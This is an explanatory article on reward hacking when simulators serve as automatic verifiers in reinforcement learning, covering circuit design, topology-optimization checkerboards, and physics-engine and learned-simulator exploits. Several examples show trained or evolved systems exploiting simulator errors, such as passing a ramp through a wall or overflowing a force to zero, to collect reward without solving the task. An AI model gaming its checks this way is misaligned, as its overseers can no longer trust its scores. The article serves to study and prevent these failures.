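# Exploiting numerical simulators used as automatic verifiers in scientific reinforcement learning

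## How a simulator becomes the judge in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. In engineering and the sciences, the reward increasingly comes from a simulator, a program that computes an approximate solution to a mathematical model of a physical system, such as the bending of a beam or the voltages in a circuit. Because the solution is only approximate, a design can score well either because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it. A submission that earns reward through an error in the scoring program, without solving the task, is an exploit. Reward hacking is the tendency of a trained or searching system to find and use exploits. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising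 their builders, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) call models trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to reward hacking.

Developers accept approximate judges because real trials take too many resources. Software usually comes with a test suite that takes few resources to run after every edit. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of language models that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that physical tasks don't come with one, so someone has to build the judge, and each real trial takes up equipment and time. A simulator can replace the real trial, but according to the survey, researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real machine.

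### The training loop

Analog circuit design is a compact example of the loop. *SAFTAC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to write netlists, text files that list a circuit's components and their connections. The language model is the policy, which in reinforcement learning means the model or controller being trained, viewed as a rule for producing submissions or actions.

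In each round, the policy receives a task that describes the circuit, its inputs and outputs, the load it must drive, and targets such as gain and power consumption. The policy writes a netlist, and a script checks its syntax and connections. An optimizer then tries different sizes for the transistors, resistors and capacitors, and runs the circuit simulator SPICE on each trial. A netlist that fails the script's check earns −1, one that passes the check but misses any target earns 0, and one whose simulated performance meets every target earns 1. The script, optimizer, simulator and reward rule together form the verifier, or checker, which is the program that checks a submission and returns the reward.

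Turning rewards into learning takes one more step. Huang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm in which the policy writes several submissions for the same task and each competes with the rest of its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula, here without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

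advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose two of eight netlists earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes the text of the successful netlists more probable and the text of the others less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. The calculation doesn't depend on why a netlist passed, so, as Gupta and Joshi conclude, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

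Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards that a program computes, with no human or learned judge. The Tülu 3 training recipe introduced the term, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular, mainly for mathematics problems with a known final answer and for code with unit tests. A simulator can also compute the reward. When the circuit simulator SPICE did so for five types of circuit, the share of designs that met all their targets on the first attempt rose from 27.4 percent before training to 71.4 percent after it. SPICE also computed those percentages, so they measure improvement in simulation, not on silicon.

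### Simulators that write the questions

A simulator can also be used in training without judging submissions. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) built Sim2Reason, which assembles random scenes of blocks, pulleys and wedges, runs them in the physics engine MuJoCo, and turns the recorded motion into questions, such as the velocity of block A after three seconds. A language model answers each question and earns the reward if its final number is within 5 percent of the recorded one. The recorded number is the reference solution, the stored answer that the verifier compares with a submission. The 5 percent is the tolerance, the largest deviation the verifier accepts, and its stated purpose is to allow for MuJoCo's numerical approximations.

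Here the simulator finishes before the policy starts, and the policy cannot choose the scene, so it cannot steer toward scenes that MuJoCo handles badly. The problems come from flawed questions. A block may hit a pulley or fall off its plane, after which the recording no longer matches the situation in the question, so the pipeline cuts each recording where a body's acceleration jumps by five standard deviations or more from its average over a short window. Other questions can be answered correctly with the wrong physics. For example, a question about a block on a movable wedge can have the same answer as a simpler problem in which the two form a single body, so a policy that treats them as one earns full reward. To find such questions, Prabhudesai and colleagues simulated each scene again with one part missing or one joint rigid, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same,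 which removed about 15 percent of the questions.

On mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a model with three billion parameters scored 5.68 percent before training, 7.14 percent after training on unfiltered questions and 13.15 percent after training on filtered ones. This was one small model tested on 77 problems, so with the filter it solved only about five more. Still, the result suggests that a modest share of questions with a shortcut can cancel most of the gain from training, even when every recorded answer is right.

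When a simulator is the judge, the policy chooses the input and the simulator runs on whatever it receives. Training can then drift toward the inputs whose quality the simulator most overestimates.

### From the real system to the verdict

Four steps separate a physical object, such as a steel bracket, from a reward, and each introduces its own error.

| Step | What happens | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|
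| Real bracket to equations | An engineer writes down equations for elastic steel and leaves out weld flaws and loose bolts | Model-form error: the equations differ from the behavior of the real system |
| Equations to discretized equations | The program divides the bracket into a finite number of cells | Discretization error: the solution on the grid differs from the exact solution |
| Discretized equations to a computed number | The computer works with a limited number of digits and stops iterating at some point | Round-off error, unfinished iteration, bugs |
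| Computed number to verdict | The verifier compares the number with a limit or a reference solution | Too wide a tolerance, or output that the verifier misreads |

Engineers have long sorted errors by stage in this way, and Oberkampf's *Uncertainty and error in computational simulations* set out to do so for complex simulations in general. A 2012 report by the National Academies of the United States distinguishes verification, which checks how well the program solves the equations, from validation, which checks how well the model represents the real system. The "verifier" in RLVR returns a reward and need not have been verified in the engineers' sense. The report's list of uncertainties includes unknown inputs and coding errors, but it doesn't cover what happens after the number is computed. An engineer used to read that number and decide. The last row of the table matters more once a program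 makes that decision many thousands of times.

A model can exploit a checker's tolerance for error. Suppose a checker for plumbing calculations accepts any flow within 0.1 liters per second of the reference. This is strict for a water main that carries 50 liters per second, but on a branch to a bathroom tap that carries 0.08, an answer of zero passes. This tolerance is absolute, meaning that it is a fixed number. A relative tolerance scales with the size of the correct answer, so a relative tolerance of 1 percent would reject zero.

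An example of discretization is a simulator that divides a steel plate into squares of 10 by 10 millimeters and stores only how full of steel each square is. The plate should be light and strong. A round hole 2 millimeters across removes about 3 percent of one square and changes the computed stress there by a few percent. In a real plate under tension, the stress at the edge of a small round hole is three times the stress far from it. A search for lightness will therefore produce tiny holes, each of which saves weight and barely changes the computed stress.

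A boundary case is an input at the edge of what the program can handle. For example, a bookshelf frame with hinged corners and no diagonal brace folds flat when pushed sideways. Its equations have no unique solution, so the solver stops with an error. If the program set the deflection to zero at the start and never overwrote it, the checker reads zero. The frame then appears to be the stiffest on record, and it is also light because it has no brace.

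### Errors that a policy can learn

The tap, the plate and the shelf are all examples of false positives, wrong submissions that the verifier accepts or scores too highly. A false negative is a correct submission that the verifier rejects, such as a sound bracket on which the solver runs out of time. Widening the tolerance reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Verifier errors do much more harm when the policy can find a pattern in them. Suppose a verifier errs at random, accepting 20 percent of wrong submissions and rejecting 10 percent of right ones, with a fresh draw at each check. A right submission then receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the gap of 0.7 matters, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Training still favors right answers, but less strongly, so learning mostly just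 takes longer. The policy cannot raise its share of lucky draws, because luck doesn't depend on any feature of the submission.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this random noise with systematic error, which is a function of the task and the submission. In the plate example, perhaps one design in a hundred has a tiny hole in it early in training. An auditor would then find a false-positive rate near 1 percent and might well approve the verifier. But each of these designs scores above its group's average, so every update makes holes a little more common, and the false-positive rate climbs even though the verifier hasn't changed. In one of the paper's runs, on arithmetic with a relative tolerance, the rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50. The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an error will do. An error is harmless if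 no submission triggers it, but it can spread if the policy triggers it often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

Most simulators are deterministic, so the same input always gives exactly the same output. Their error therefore depends only on the submission. A policy can learn the part of the error that follows patterns, such as error associated with small holes in a design, but it cannot generalize from the part that varies erratically between nearly identical designs.

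### The best of 10,000

Even errors that follow no pattern distort a search, because the search keeps the design with the highest score. Suppose 10,000 brackets would all fail at exactly 1,000 kilograms. The simulator's error for each bracket is fixed, and the errors are independent across brackets and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Each score is the true load plus the error. Since the true load is the same for every bracket, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

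No exact formula gives the average of the largest of *n* normal draws, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, but good approximations exist. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, in units of *s*. For *n* = 10,000 this is 3.86, slightly above the true value of about 3.85. If *s* is 20 kilograms, the winning bracket scores 1,077 on average, though it is no stronger than the other 9,999. The excess grows with optimization pressure, meaning how hard a system searches or trains for a higher score, but at a slowing rate. It is 2.5 *s* for the best of a hundred designs and about 4.9 *s* for the best of a million.

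The expected excess is largest when all the candidates are equally good. If the true loads also vary, normally and independently of the errors, with standard deviation *t*, it falls to 3.85 *s*²/√(*s*² + *t*²). This is 2.7 *s* when *t* equals *s*, and 1.2 *s* when *t* is three times as large, because more of the winner's score then comes from its true quality. Late in a search, the surviving candidates tend to be close in quality, so the expected excess moves back toward 3.85 *s*.

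*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis. The same bias was rediscovered several times, including in economics, and according to *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) it can lead to poor policies in reinforcement learning. In a noisy laboratory test, retesting the winner corrects the bias, because the second measurement has a new error and averages 1,000 kilograms. A deterministic simulator returns 1,077 every time, so only a check with different errors, such as a simulation on a finer grid or a physical test of a real bracket, can reveal the 77-kilogram overestimate.

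### What did the optimizing

Any process that searches for high scores can run into these errors, not just a neural network in training. The following sections therefore identify what did the optimizing in each case: trained weights, a program search guided by a language model, or a classical optimizer.

What an exploit can prove depends on how the simulator's score is used. When reward changes a model's weights, as in Huang and colleagues' work or in *AutoFOAM* (2026), which trains a language model on the outcomes of fluid-dynamics simulations, the model can carry a learned exploit over to new tasks. A guided search leaves the weights unchanged. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes up to three designs per round, a finite-element program (one that solves equations on a mesh of small cells) scores them, and the results go back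 to the model as text. An exploit from such a loop is in a design file that an engineer can inspect. Classical optimizers, such as evolutionary algorithms and gradient methods, adjust designs without a language model, so their exploits are evidence about the simulator and only indirectly about what a language model would learn from it.

One system can combine a language model with a classical optimizer. In the circuit work, the language model chooses the layout, Bayesian optimization chooses the component sizes, and both use SPICE results as feedback. If the optimizer found sizes that exploited a flaw in SPICE, the language model would receive the reward, and training would then favor layouts that make the exploit possible.

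## Checkerboard structures in finite element design

Structural engineers encountered a simulator exploit in the 1990s without using machine learning. It arose in topology optimization, a method Bendsøe and Kikuchi introduced in 1988. An engineer specifies the space a part may fill, its loads, its supports and an amount of material, and a classical optimizer determines where the material goes and how many holes the part has. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reviews the ways the results go wrong. One problem is that some regions of a part alternate between solid and empty cells like a checkerboard. The simulator scores these regions as very stiff, but they would have almost no stiffness if built.

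### How the optimizer places material

The program divides the available space into small cells and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The finite element method then computes how far the part moves under its load by solving K u = F. Here F lists the forces, u lists the displacements, and the stiffness matrix K combines the stiffness of every cell. A common score is the compliance:

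compliance = F · u

Compliance is the load multiplied by the displacement it causes, so a lower value means a stiffer part. The optimizer minimizes compliance without exceeding the allowed amount of material.

A real bracket either has steel at a given point or doesn't, but a search over all-or-nothing cells often fails on large grids. Many programs therefore allow intermediate densities and make them a bad bargain. A popular rule, SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization), sets

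cell stiffness = density^p × stiffness of solid material

With the common choice p = 3, a half-full cell uses half the material of a solid one and supplies an eighth of its stiffness. In each round, the optimizer calculates each cell's sensitivity, the change in compliance from a small increase in that cell's density. It then moves material from cells where adding density reduces compliance only slightly to cells where it reduces compliance more, and solves the equations again.

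### Why the checkerboard scores well

In a checkerboard, each solid cell touches other solid cells only at its corners. A corner has no width to carry a force, so a real checkerboard with empty gaps has no stiffness. Sigmund and Petersson recount that engineers at first believed the pattern was some sort of optimal microstructure. In 1995 Díaz and Sigmund compared the computed stiffness of checkerboards with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboard's stiffness was an artifact of the simulation.

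The simulations used four-node elements, square cells with a node at each corner. The program computes displacements only at the nodes and interpolates between them inside each cell. The artificial stiffness follows in four steps:

1. Stretch a large checkerboard evenly. If every node moves exactly as an even stretch requires, solid and empty cells all deform by the same amount.
2. In a real checkerboard, the solid squares would stay almost undeformed and the gaps would take up the movement. To imitate this, the nodes would have to depart from the even stretch. In a pattern that repeats every two cells, only one kind of departure is possible: every other node shifts one way and the rest shift the opposite way.
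3. This shift stretches one half of each cell and compresses the other half equally. On average it relieves none of the strain in the solid cells, and it takes extra energy.
4. An elastic structure comes to rest in the state of lowest energy, so the nodes keep to the even stretch. Every solid cell then carries a full load, and the pattern has exactly half the stiffness of solid material.

In the simulation, the checkerboard has half the stiffness of solid material, the theoretical maximum for any mixture of half solid and half void. Under SIMP with p = 3, the same amount of material spread evenly has only an eighth, so the checkerboard appears four times as stiff. This ratio doesn't depend on cell size. A finer grid therefore doesn't help if the design cells shrink with it, because the optimizer can lay out the same pattern at the smaller scale.

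Heat conduction has an exact answer to compare against, because a checkerboard's true conductivity is the geometric mean of its two materials' conductivities. If the "empty" cells conduct a millionth as well as the solid ones, the checkerboard conducts 0.001 times as well as solid material. Four-node elements give 0.5, which is 500 times the true value.

The size of the false advantage also depends on the load. The table lists the checkerboard's computed stiffness and the highest stiffness any real half-full arrangement can achieve, each as a fraction of the stiffness of solid material under the same load. It assumes a Poisson's ratio of one third, roughly that of aluminum.

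| Load | Best real arrangement | Checkerboard, as computed |
|---|---|---|
| Pull in one direction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shear | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Equal pull in two directions | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under a pull in one direction, plain parallel bars score as well as a checkerboard, so the optimizer gains nothing from using one. Under the other two loads, no real structure can match the checkerboard's computed score. This fits *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013), where the pattern on a cantilever beam appeared in the region of high shear stress.

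### When a finer grid gives a different design

Topology optimization has a second problem that looks similar but has a different cause, which Sigmund and Petersson call mesh dependence. They optimized the same beam on grids of 600 and 5,400 elements. The finer grid produced a much more detailed structure, with more and thinner bars, whereas an engineer would have hoped for the first design at higher resolution.

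For a fixed amount of material, adding more and smaller holes generally makes a part stiffer. Each finer grid therefore permits a better design, and the original problem has no best solution. A design with thin bars may be impractical to manufacture, but it isn't an exploit, because the simulator scores its stiffness correctly.

An engineer can tell a checkerboard from a structure of properly resolved bars by keeping the design fixed and recomputing its stiffness on a finer grid. The computed stiffness of the bars stays roughly the same, while that of the checkerboard keeps falling as the grid gets finer.

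### Remedies and their costs

Many commercial packages automatically smoothed their output images, which hid checkerboards by blurring them into a plausible gray but left the stiffness error uncorrected. Sigmund and Petersson warn against this practice.

A more direct remedy is to improve the physics by using elements with eight or nine nodes. These can deform in more ways, so they overestimate the checkerboard's stiffness less, but they take substantially more computing time. They also don't always prevent checkerboards. In one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples, they did so under SIMP only when p was below 2.29. A likely reason is that the checkerboard only has to appear stiffer than uniform gray material of the same density. At half density and p = 2.29, gray material has about 20 percent of solid stiffness, so the simulated stiffness of the checkerboard was presumably still about that high.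 At p = 3, gray material has only 12.5 percent. An exploit can therefore remain after a simulator's error is reduced, as long as it still scores higher than legitimate designs.

Using several finite elements for each design cell also reduces the error but again requires more computation. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) instead uses an estimate of the finite element error to guide the search away from designs that the simulator models inaccurately. On a heat-conduction problem with 32,768 elements, plain SIMP produced checkerboards with large errors. Including the error estimate produced a tree-like design of the kind long known for this problem.

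Filters take less computing time. Sigmund's sensitivity filter of 1994 replaces each cell's sensitivity with a weighted average over the cell and its eight neighbors. A later version averages over every cell within a chosen radius, with weights that fall steadily to zero at the edge. Solid and empty neighbors then have similar sensitivities, so the optimizer tends to treat them alike. The filter is easy to program and works well, but the optimizer no longer follows the true slope of its score. Sigmund and Petersson concede that with such heuristics one "simply produces pictures that people want to see", without knowing which problem the heuristics solve.

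A density filter averages the design's densities within a fixed radius before the simulator computes stiffness, so a fine checkerboard becomes nearly uniform gray and gets the low stiffness of gray material. For this filter, Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, proved that a best design exists and that finite element solutions approach such a design as the grid becomes finer. At the edges of the part, the averaging region extends past the boundary. If the program treats the outside as empty, the filtered density can't reach 1 at the edge, but if it rescales the average there, it pushes material toward the edge. Bourdin avoided both effects by extending the design beyond its boundary with mirrored and shifted copies.

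Another approach limits how intricate a design may be. A perimeter limit caps the total length of all edges, including those of holes, which rules out large checkerboards because they consist almost entirely of edges. The engineer has to find a suitable cap by experiment, and too low a cap can leave no permissible design. The usual way of measuring the perimeter also introduces a discretization error, because a straight edge at 45 degrees becomes a staircase √2 times as long on a square grid. The limit therefore favors edges parallel to the grid. A cap on how fast the density may change from point to point controls the minimum width of the bars more directly, but it can add as many as two constraints per cell, and Sigmund and Petersson considered it too slow for practical work.

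Rahmatalla and Swan (2004), in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, object that filters and perimeter limits make the engineer choose a value that strongly affects the result. They stored densities at the nodes and interpolated between them, which eliminated element-by-element checkerboards because the density couldn't jump from solid to empty at an element boundary. On a coarse grid of 60 by 10 elements, though, their beam had layers and islands of material that were hard to interpret as a structure. These faded as the grid became finer, and a perimeter limit removed them even on the coarse grid.

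### A proof for ever finer grids

None of these trials rules out checkerboards on untested grids. Earlier proofs for density filters also left this possibility open, because they guaranteed only that the unfiltered densities approach a solution on average. For example, if a strip alternates between +1 and −1 in ever narrower bands, its average over any fixed stretch approaches zero, but its value at almost every point stays 1 away from zero. A checkerboard that keeps getting finer can converge in the same sense, which mathematicians call weak convergence.

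Papadopoulos (2023), in *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, closed this gap by proving strong convergence, in which the typical distance from the limit at individual points also shrinks to zero. The proof covers density filters and penalties on rapid changes in density. It applies to every isolated local optimum of the continuous problem, meaning one with no other optimum arbitrarily close by. Some sequence of finite element optima converges strongly to each such optimum, so a checkerboard cannot persist along that sequence.

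The guarantee applies only in the limit of ever finer grids, so it doesn't certify a design on any particular grid. It also doesn't ensure that an optimizer will follow the good sequence it proves to exist. Whether optima are isolated in the required sense is an open problem, although numerical examples suggest that they often are. The proof doesn't cover the popular sensitivity filter.

### The same flaw inside the cells

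The flaw came back when engineers tried to save computing time. The finite element solution takes most of the computation in topology optimization, so multiresolution methods compute the physics on a coarse grid and divide each element into many smaller design cells, called voxels. In *QR-patterns*, Gupta, Langelaar and van Keulen (2018) optimized a cantilever this way on 20 by 10 elements, each with 4 by 4 voxels. The result contained patches of material that resembled QR codes, and many of the patches were disconnected from one another. The computed compliance was 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ times the value on a finer reference grid, which means the method underestimated how far the part would deform under load by a factor of nearly three million.

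Inside each element, the program describes displacement with a smooth polynomial. A real gap between two pieces of material lets them move apart abruptly, which a smooth curve can't reproduce, so the simulated gap transmits force as if it contained material. Higher-degree polynomials help, but not enough when the gap is narrow. A polynomial of degree 4 was adequate for a gap nine tenths as high as the element, while even degree 12 was inadequate for a gap one tenth as high.

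Filtering with too small a radius could raise the polynomial degree the program needed. In a test on a fixed design with one solid half and one empty half, the program needed degree 8 without a filter and at least degree 10 with a filter radius of 2.4 voxels, because the blur had narrowed the gap. A radius of 5 voxels filled the gap completely, and low degrees were enough. Gupta and colleagues therefore chose the radius by running the optimizer on single elements, which takes little computing time. A radius of 2.6 voxels gave about 90 percent accuracy or better under three kinds of load. On the full cantilever, with 8 by 8 voxels per element and polynomials of degree 6, the computed compliance was 98 percent of the reference value. However, the filtered designs lost fine detail and had blurred, gray edges.

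Gupta and colleagues write that the optimizer "prefers to exploit" artificially stiff designs, but repeated selection on a biased score is enough to produce this kind of exploit, without intent or intelligence. Their optimizer was a rule for shifting material according to sensitivities, with no representation of the simulator's flaw. In the single-element tests, it couldn't start from an evenly filled square because no voxel was better than any other, so the researchers had to alter the density of the top-right voxel slightly. From that start, it arrived at disconnected designs whose stiffness the simulator overestimated by a factor of 10⁸.

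## Simulated creatures and fusion plasma control

A controller, such as a program that drives a robot's joints, acts while the simulation is running, whereas a bracket is complete before a simulator scores it. Each action starts from the state that the earlier steps produced, so an error too small to notice in one step can build up over thousands of them, and training can favor the motions in which it builds up fastest.

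### Free energy from a coarse time step

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how this works. Let x be its distance from rest, v its velocity and w its frequency in radians per second. Per unit of mass, its energy is (v² + w²x²)/2, which stays constant in reality. A simulator advances the weight in time steps of length h. The simplest method, explicit Euler, holds the velocity and the force fixed during each step:

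new x = x + h v

new v = v − h w² x

When these go into the energy formula, the terms containing x times v cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + (wh)²) × old energy

The factor exceeds 1 at every position and velocity, so the weight gains energy at every step. With wh = 0.1, the gain is 1 percent per step. After 1,000 steps, or about 16 swings, the energy has grown by a factor of about 21,000 and the swings are 145 times as wide. If the reward were for speed, a policy that did nothing would receive a very high reward.

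Halving the time step exposes the artifact. The same period now takes 2,000 steps with wh = 0.05, and the energy grows by a factor of about 150. A real gain wouldn't depend on the step size. An automated test of energy conservation would also catch the error.

The problem nearly disappears if the program updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the weight. This version, semi-implicit Euler, takes no extra computation and exactly conserves the quantity v² + w²x² − hw²xv. At wh = 0.1 the last term is at most 5 percent of the sum of the other two, so the energy stays within about 11 percent of its starting value however long the simulation runs.

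Friction can hide the flaw in explicit Euler. If friction slows the weight at a rate of c times its velocity, each step multiplies the square of the swing's width by 1 − ch + (wh)². Slow swings correctly die away, but swings with w²h greater than c keep growing. With a step of 0.01 seconds and c = 1 per second, the boundary is about 1.6 swings per second, so testing the simulator only on slower movements will not reveal the flaw.

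### Exploits in physics engines

Karl Sims ran into this error in the 1990s while evolving virtual creatures made of connected blocks. An evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the creatures that scored best at swimming, walking or jumping. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some swimmers then evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring calculation suggests why fast twitching worked. Without friction, doubling the frequency from wh = 0.1 to 0.2 raises the gain over 1,000 steps from 21,000 to about 10¹⁷.

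Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug, in which the collision code threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. Other creatures grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. This was a flaw in the reward rather than the simulator, since real towers also fall. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed, but the twitching and jumping required repairs to the simulator.

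In later work by Cheney and colleagues, soft robots evolved to exploit the rule that set the simulator's time step. To save computation, the simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with an upward force. The added energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for the time step.

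A simulator can also fail in how it stores numbers. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalized high forces on the plane and pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They braked so violently that the computed force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero, which counted as a gentle landing.

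These cases are historical, and the optimizers were evolutionary algorithms. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by the researchers involved, so the collection is evidence that such exploits occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning have also exploited physics engines. Dharna and colleagues retell the hide-and-seek experiments of Baker and colleagues (2020), in which two teams trained against each other in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiding team exploited an error in how the engine handled contact. They learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers exploited a rule written by the simulation's builders, which let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. They learned to stand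 on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter.

Faulty models of individual objects can also cause problems. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) warns that a simulated object can satisfy the solver and allow a task to succeed while moving in physically impossible ways, such as starting to move before the robot touches it. To find such faults, people steer a simulated robot for a minute or two per object and rate whether the object glitches, passes through itself or explodes.

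### How an overlap becomes speed

Solid objects can't occupy the same space, but simulated ones often overlap slightly after a time step. MuJoCo removes an overlap gradually over several steps. PhysX, another widely used engine, removes it within one step unless that would push the objects apart faster than a limit the user can set.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, measured what this can do when a robot places a can in a thin-walled basket. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection mishandled very small pieces of the basket wall, so the engine calculated a typical overlap of 21.5 millimeters where the can and wall weren't touching. Removing that overlap in a single 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 meters per second, so the can flew out.

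The researchers found the cause by recording every motor command, replaying the episode exactly and changing one solver setting at a time. They also placed the can in the basket at 300 resting positions without a robot, and PhysX ejected it in 91 percent of them. More solver iterations, which normally make a simulation more accurate, left that share at 90 percent and nearly doubled the exit speed, presumably because the solver removed the false overlap more thoroughly. Limiting the separation speed to 0.1 meters per second prevented every ejection.

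The error usually counted against the policy, because the benchmark scored a correctly placed can as a failure. With a smaller detection threshold, one model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, so the ejections are mostly false negatives, not exploits. If the policy were rewarded for throwing the can as far as possible, the same bug would produce false positives, which training could reinforce.

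According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which artifacts an optimizer can find. Changing one of these settings to save computing time may therefore remove one exploit and introduce another.

### Simulators learned from recordings

Some simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what happens next, rather than using equations of motion. A policy then trains on these predictions. In a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, also described by Dharna and colleagues, a controller trained inside a learned version of the video game Doom. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs in some runs and made fireballs disappear as they formed. Moving this way does not have these effects in the real game.

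*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on rebuilt versions of the learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. These versions predicted held-out recordings accurately, but policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes with full physics. The simulators built from a single network had predicted a fall in at most one of 512 episodes.

None of the 10,000 rows of training data contained a fall, so the networks had no examples of one to learn from. The failed policies' simulated states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of the original researchers' policy. Accuracy on held-out recordings couldn't reveal the problem, because those recordings also showed only successful walking.

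### A plasma controller that worked on the real machine

Training in a flawed simulator can still produce a useful controller. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in simulation and ran them without further tuning on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a hot, electrically conducting gas. Each policy read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target.

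The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and vessel, and found the plasma's shape from the balance between magnetic force and pressure. It described the pressure and current inside the plasma with simple curves that had a few adjustable parameters, and didn't model how heat and current spread. It took five time steps for every action, and the policy couldn't affect their length, so the policy couldn't use the soft robots' exploit.

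The researchers knew of some conditions that the simulator represented poorly. They kept the policy out of them with a technique they call learned-region avoidance, which combines two measures:

- **Termination:** when the plasma or coils reach a specified condition, the simulation stops and the policy receives a large negative reward. The policy cannot collect false reward in a badly modeled region, and it also loses whatever it could have earned in the rest of the episode.
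- **Reward terms:** the policy loses some reward as it approaches an undesirable condition, so it can learn to stay away or pass through quickly.

TCV's power supplies could get stuck at zero current when a coil's current changed direction and the requested voltage was too low. This behavior was hard to model, so the researchers added a reward for keeping the currents away from zero. The trained policy then requested a high voltage whenever a current had to cross zero, which kept the currents from sticking in the real coils.

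The researchers made other corrections after the policy's behavior revealed an omission. The reward did not penalize electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, and training tended to produce a combination of currents in two sets of coils that created those forces, so they added a reward term to keep the currents close together.

Termination rules can change behavior a great deal. Simulated walking robots usually have a rule that ends the episode when the torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and colleagues removed this rule, a humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. The rule had excluded a family of movements that nobody had thought to forbid separately. However, a termination rule protects only against conditions someone has thought to specify, so a policy can still exploit an unknown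 simulator error in the states the rule allows.

### What the hardware tests showed

On TCV, the policy took over a plasma, stretched it, moved it by 10 centimeters and returned it to its starting condition. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimeters in the shape, below the researchers' limits of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters. Other policies produced more difficult shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the test.

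These results are strong evidence that the policies didn't depend on exploits that fail on the real machine. The shape measurements aren't completely independent of the simulator, though, because a program inferred each shape from magnetic readings using the same force-balance equation as the simulator. The inferred boundaries typically agreed with camera images to about 1 centimeter, and a camera also showed the two separate plasmas.

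Policies that scored better in simulation didn't always perform better on a real tokamak. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with a stricter reward for accuracy and compared it with two other policies on a simple task, holding the plasma's shape for one second.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
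|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The policy trained with the stricter reward had half the previous policy's error in simulation but a larger error on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the third policy was less robust to this. They also warn that reinforcement learning is known to overfit to imperfect simulators. The table lists only one real discharge per policy, and the last two policies' real errors differ by less than 0.2 centimeters, so the increase may be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the simulator had become a poor guide to further improvement, since the real error was now almost five times the simulated one.

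On a more difficult task, the stricter reward cut the error in positioning two key points of the magnetic field from 3.66 to 1.74 centimeters on the machine. However, the plasma became unstable, and the discharge ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of control, 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. The error figure covers only the time before the disruption. Degrave and colleagues had already cautioned that penalizing disruptions in simulation doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid them, and had recommended a separate protection system for machines that can't tolerate disruptions.

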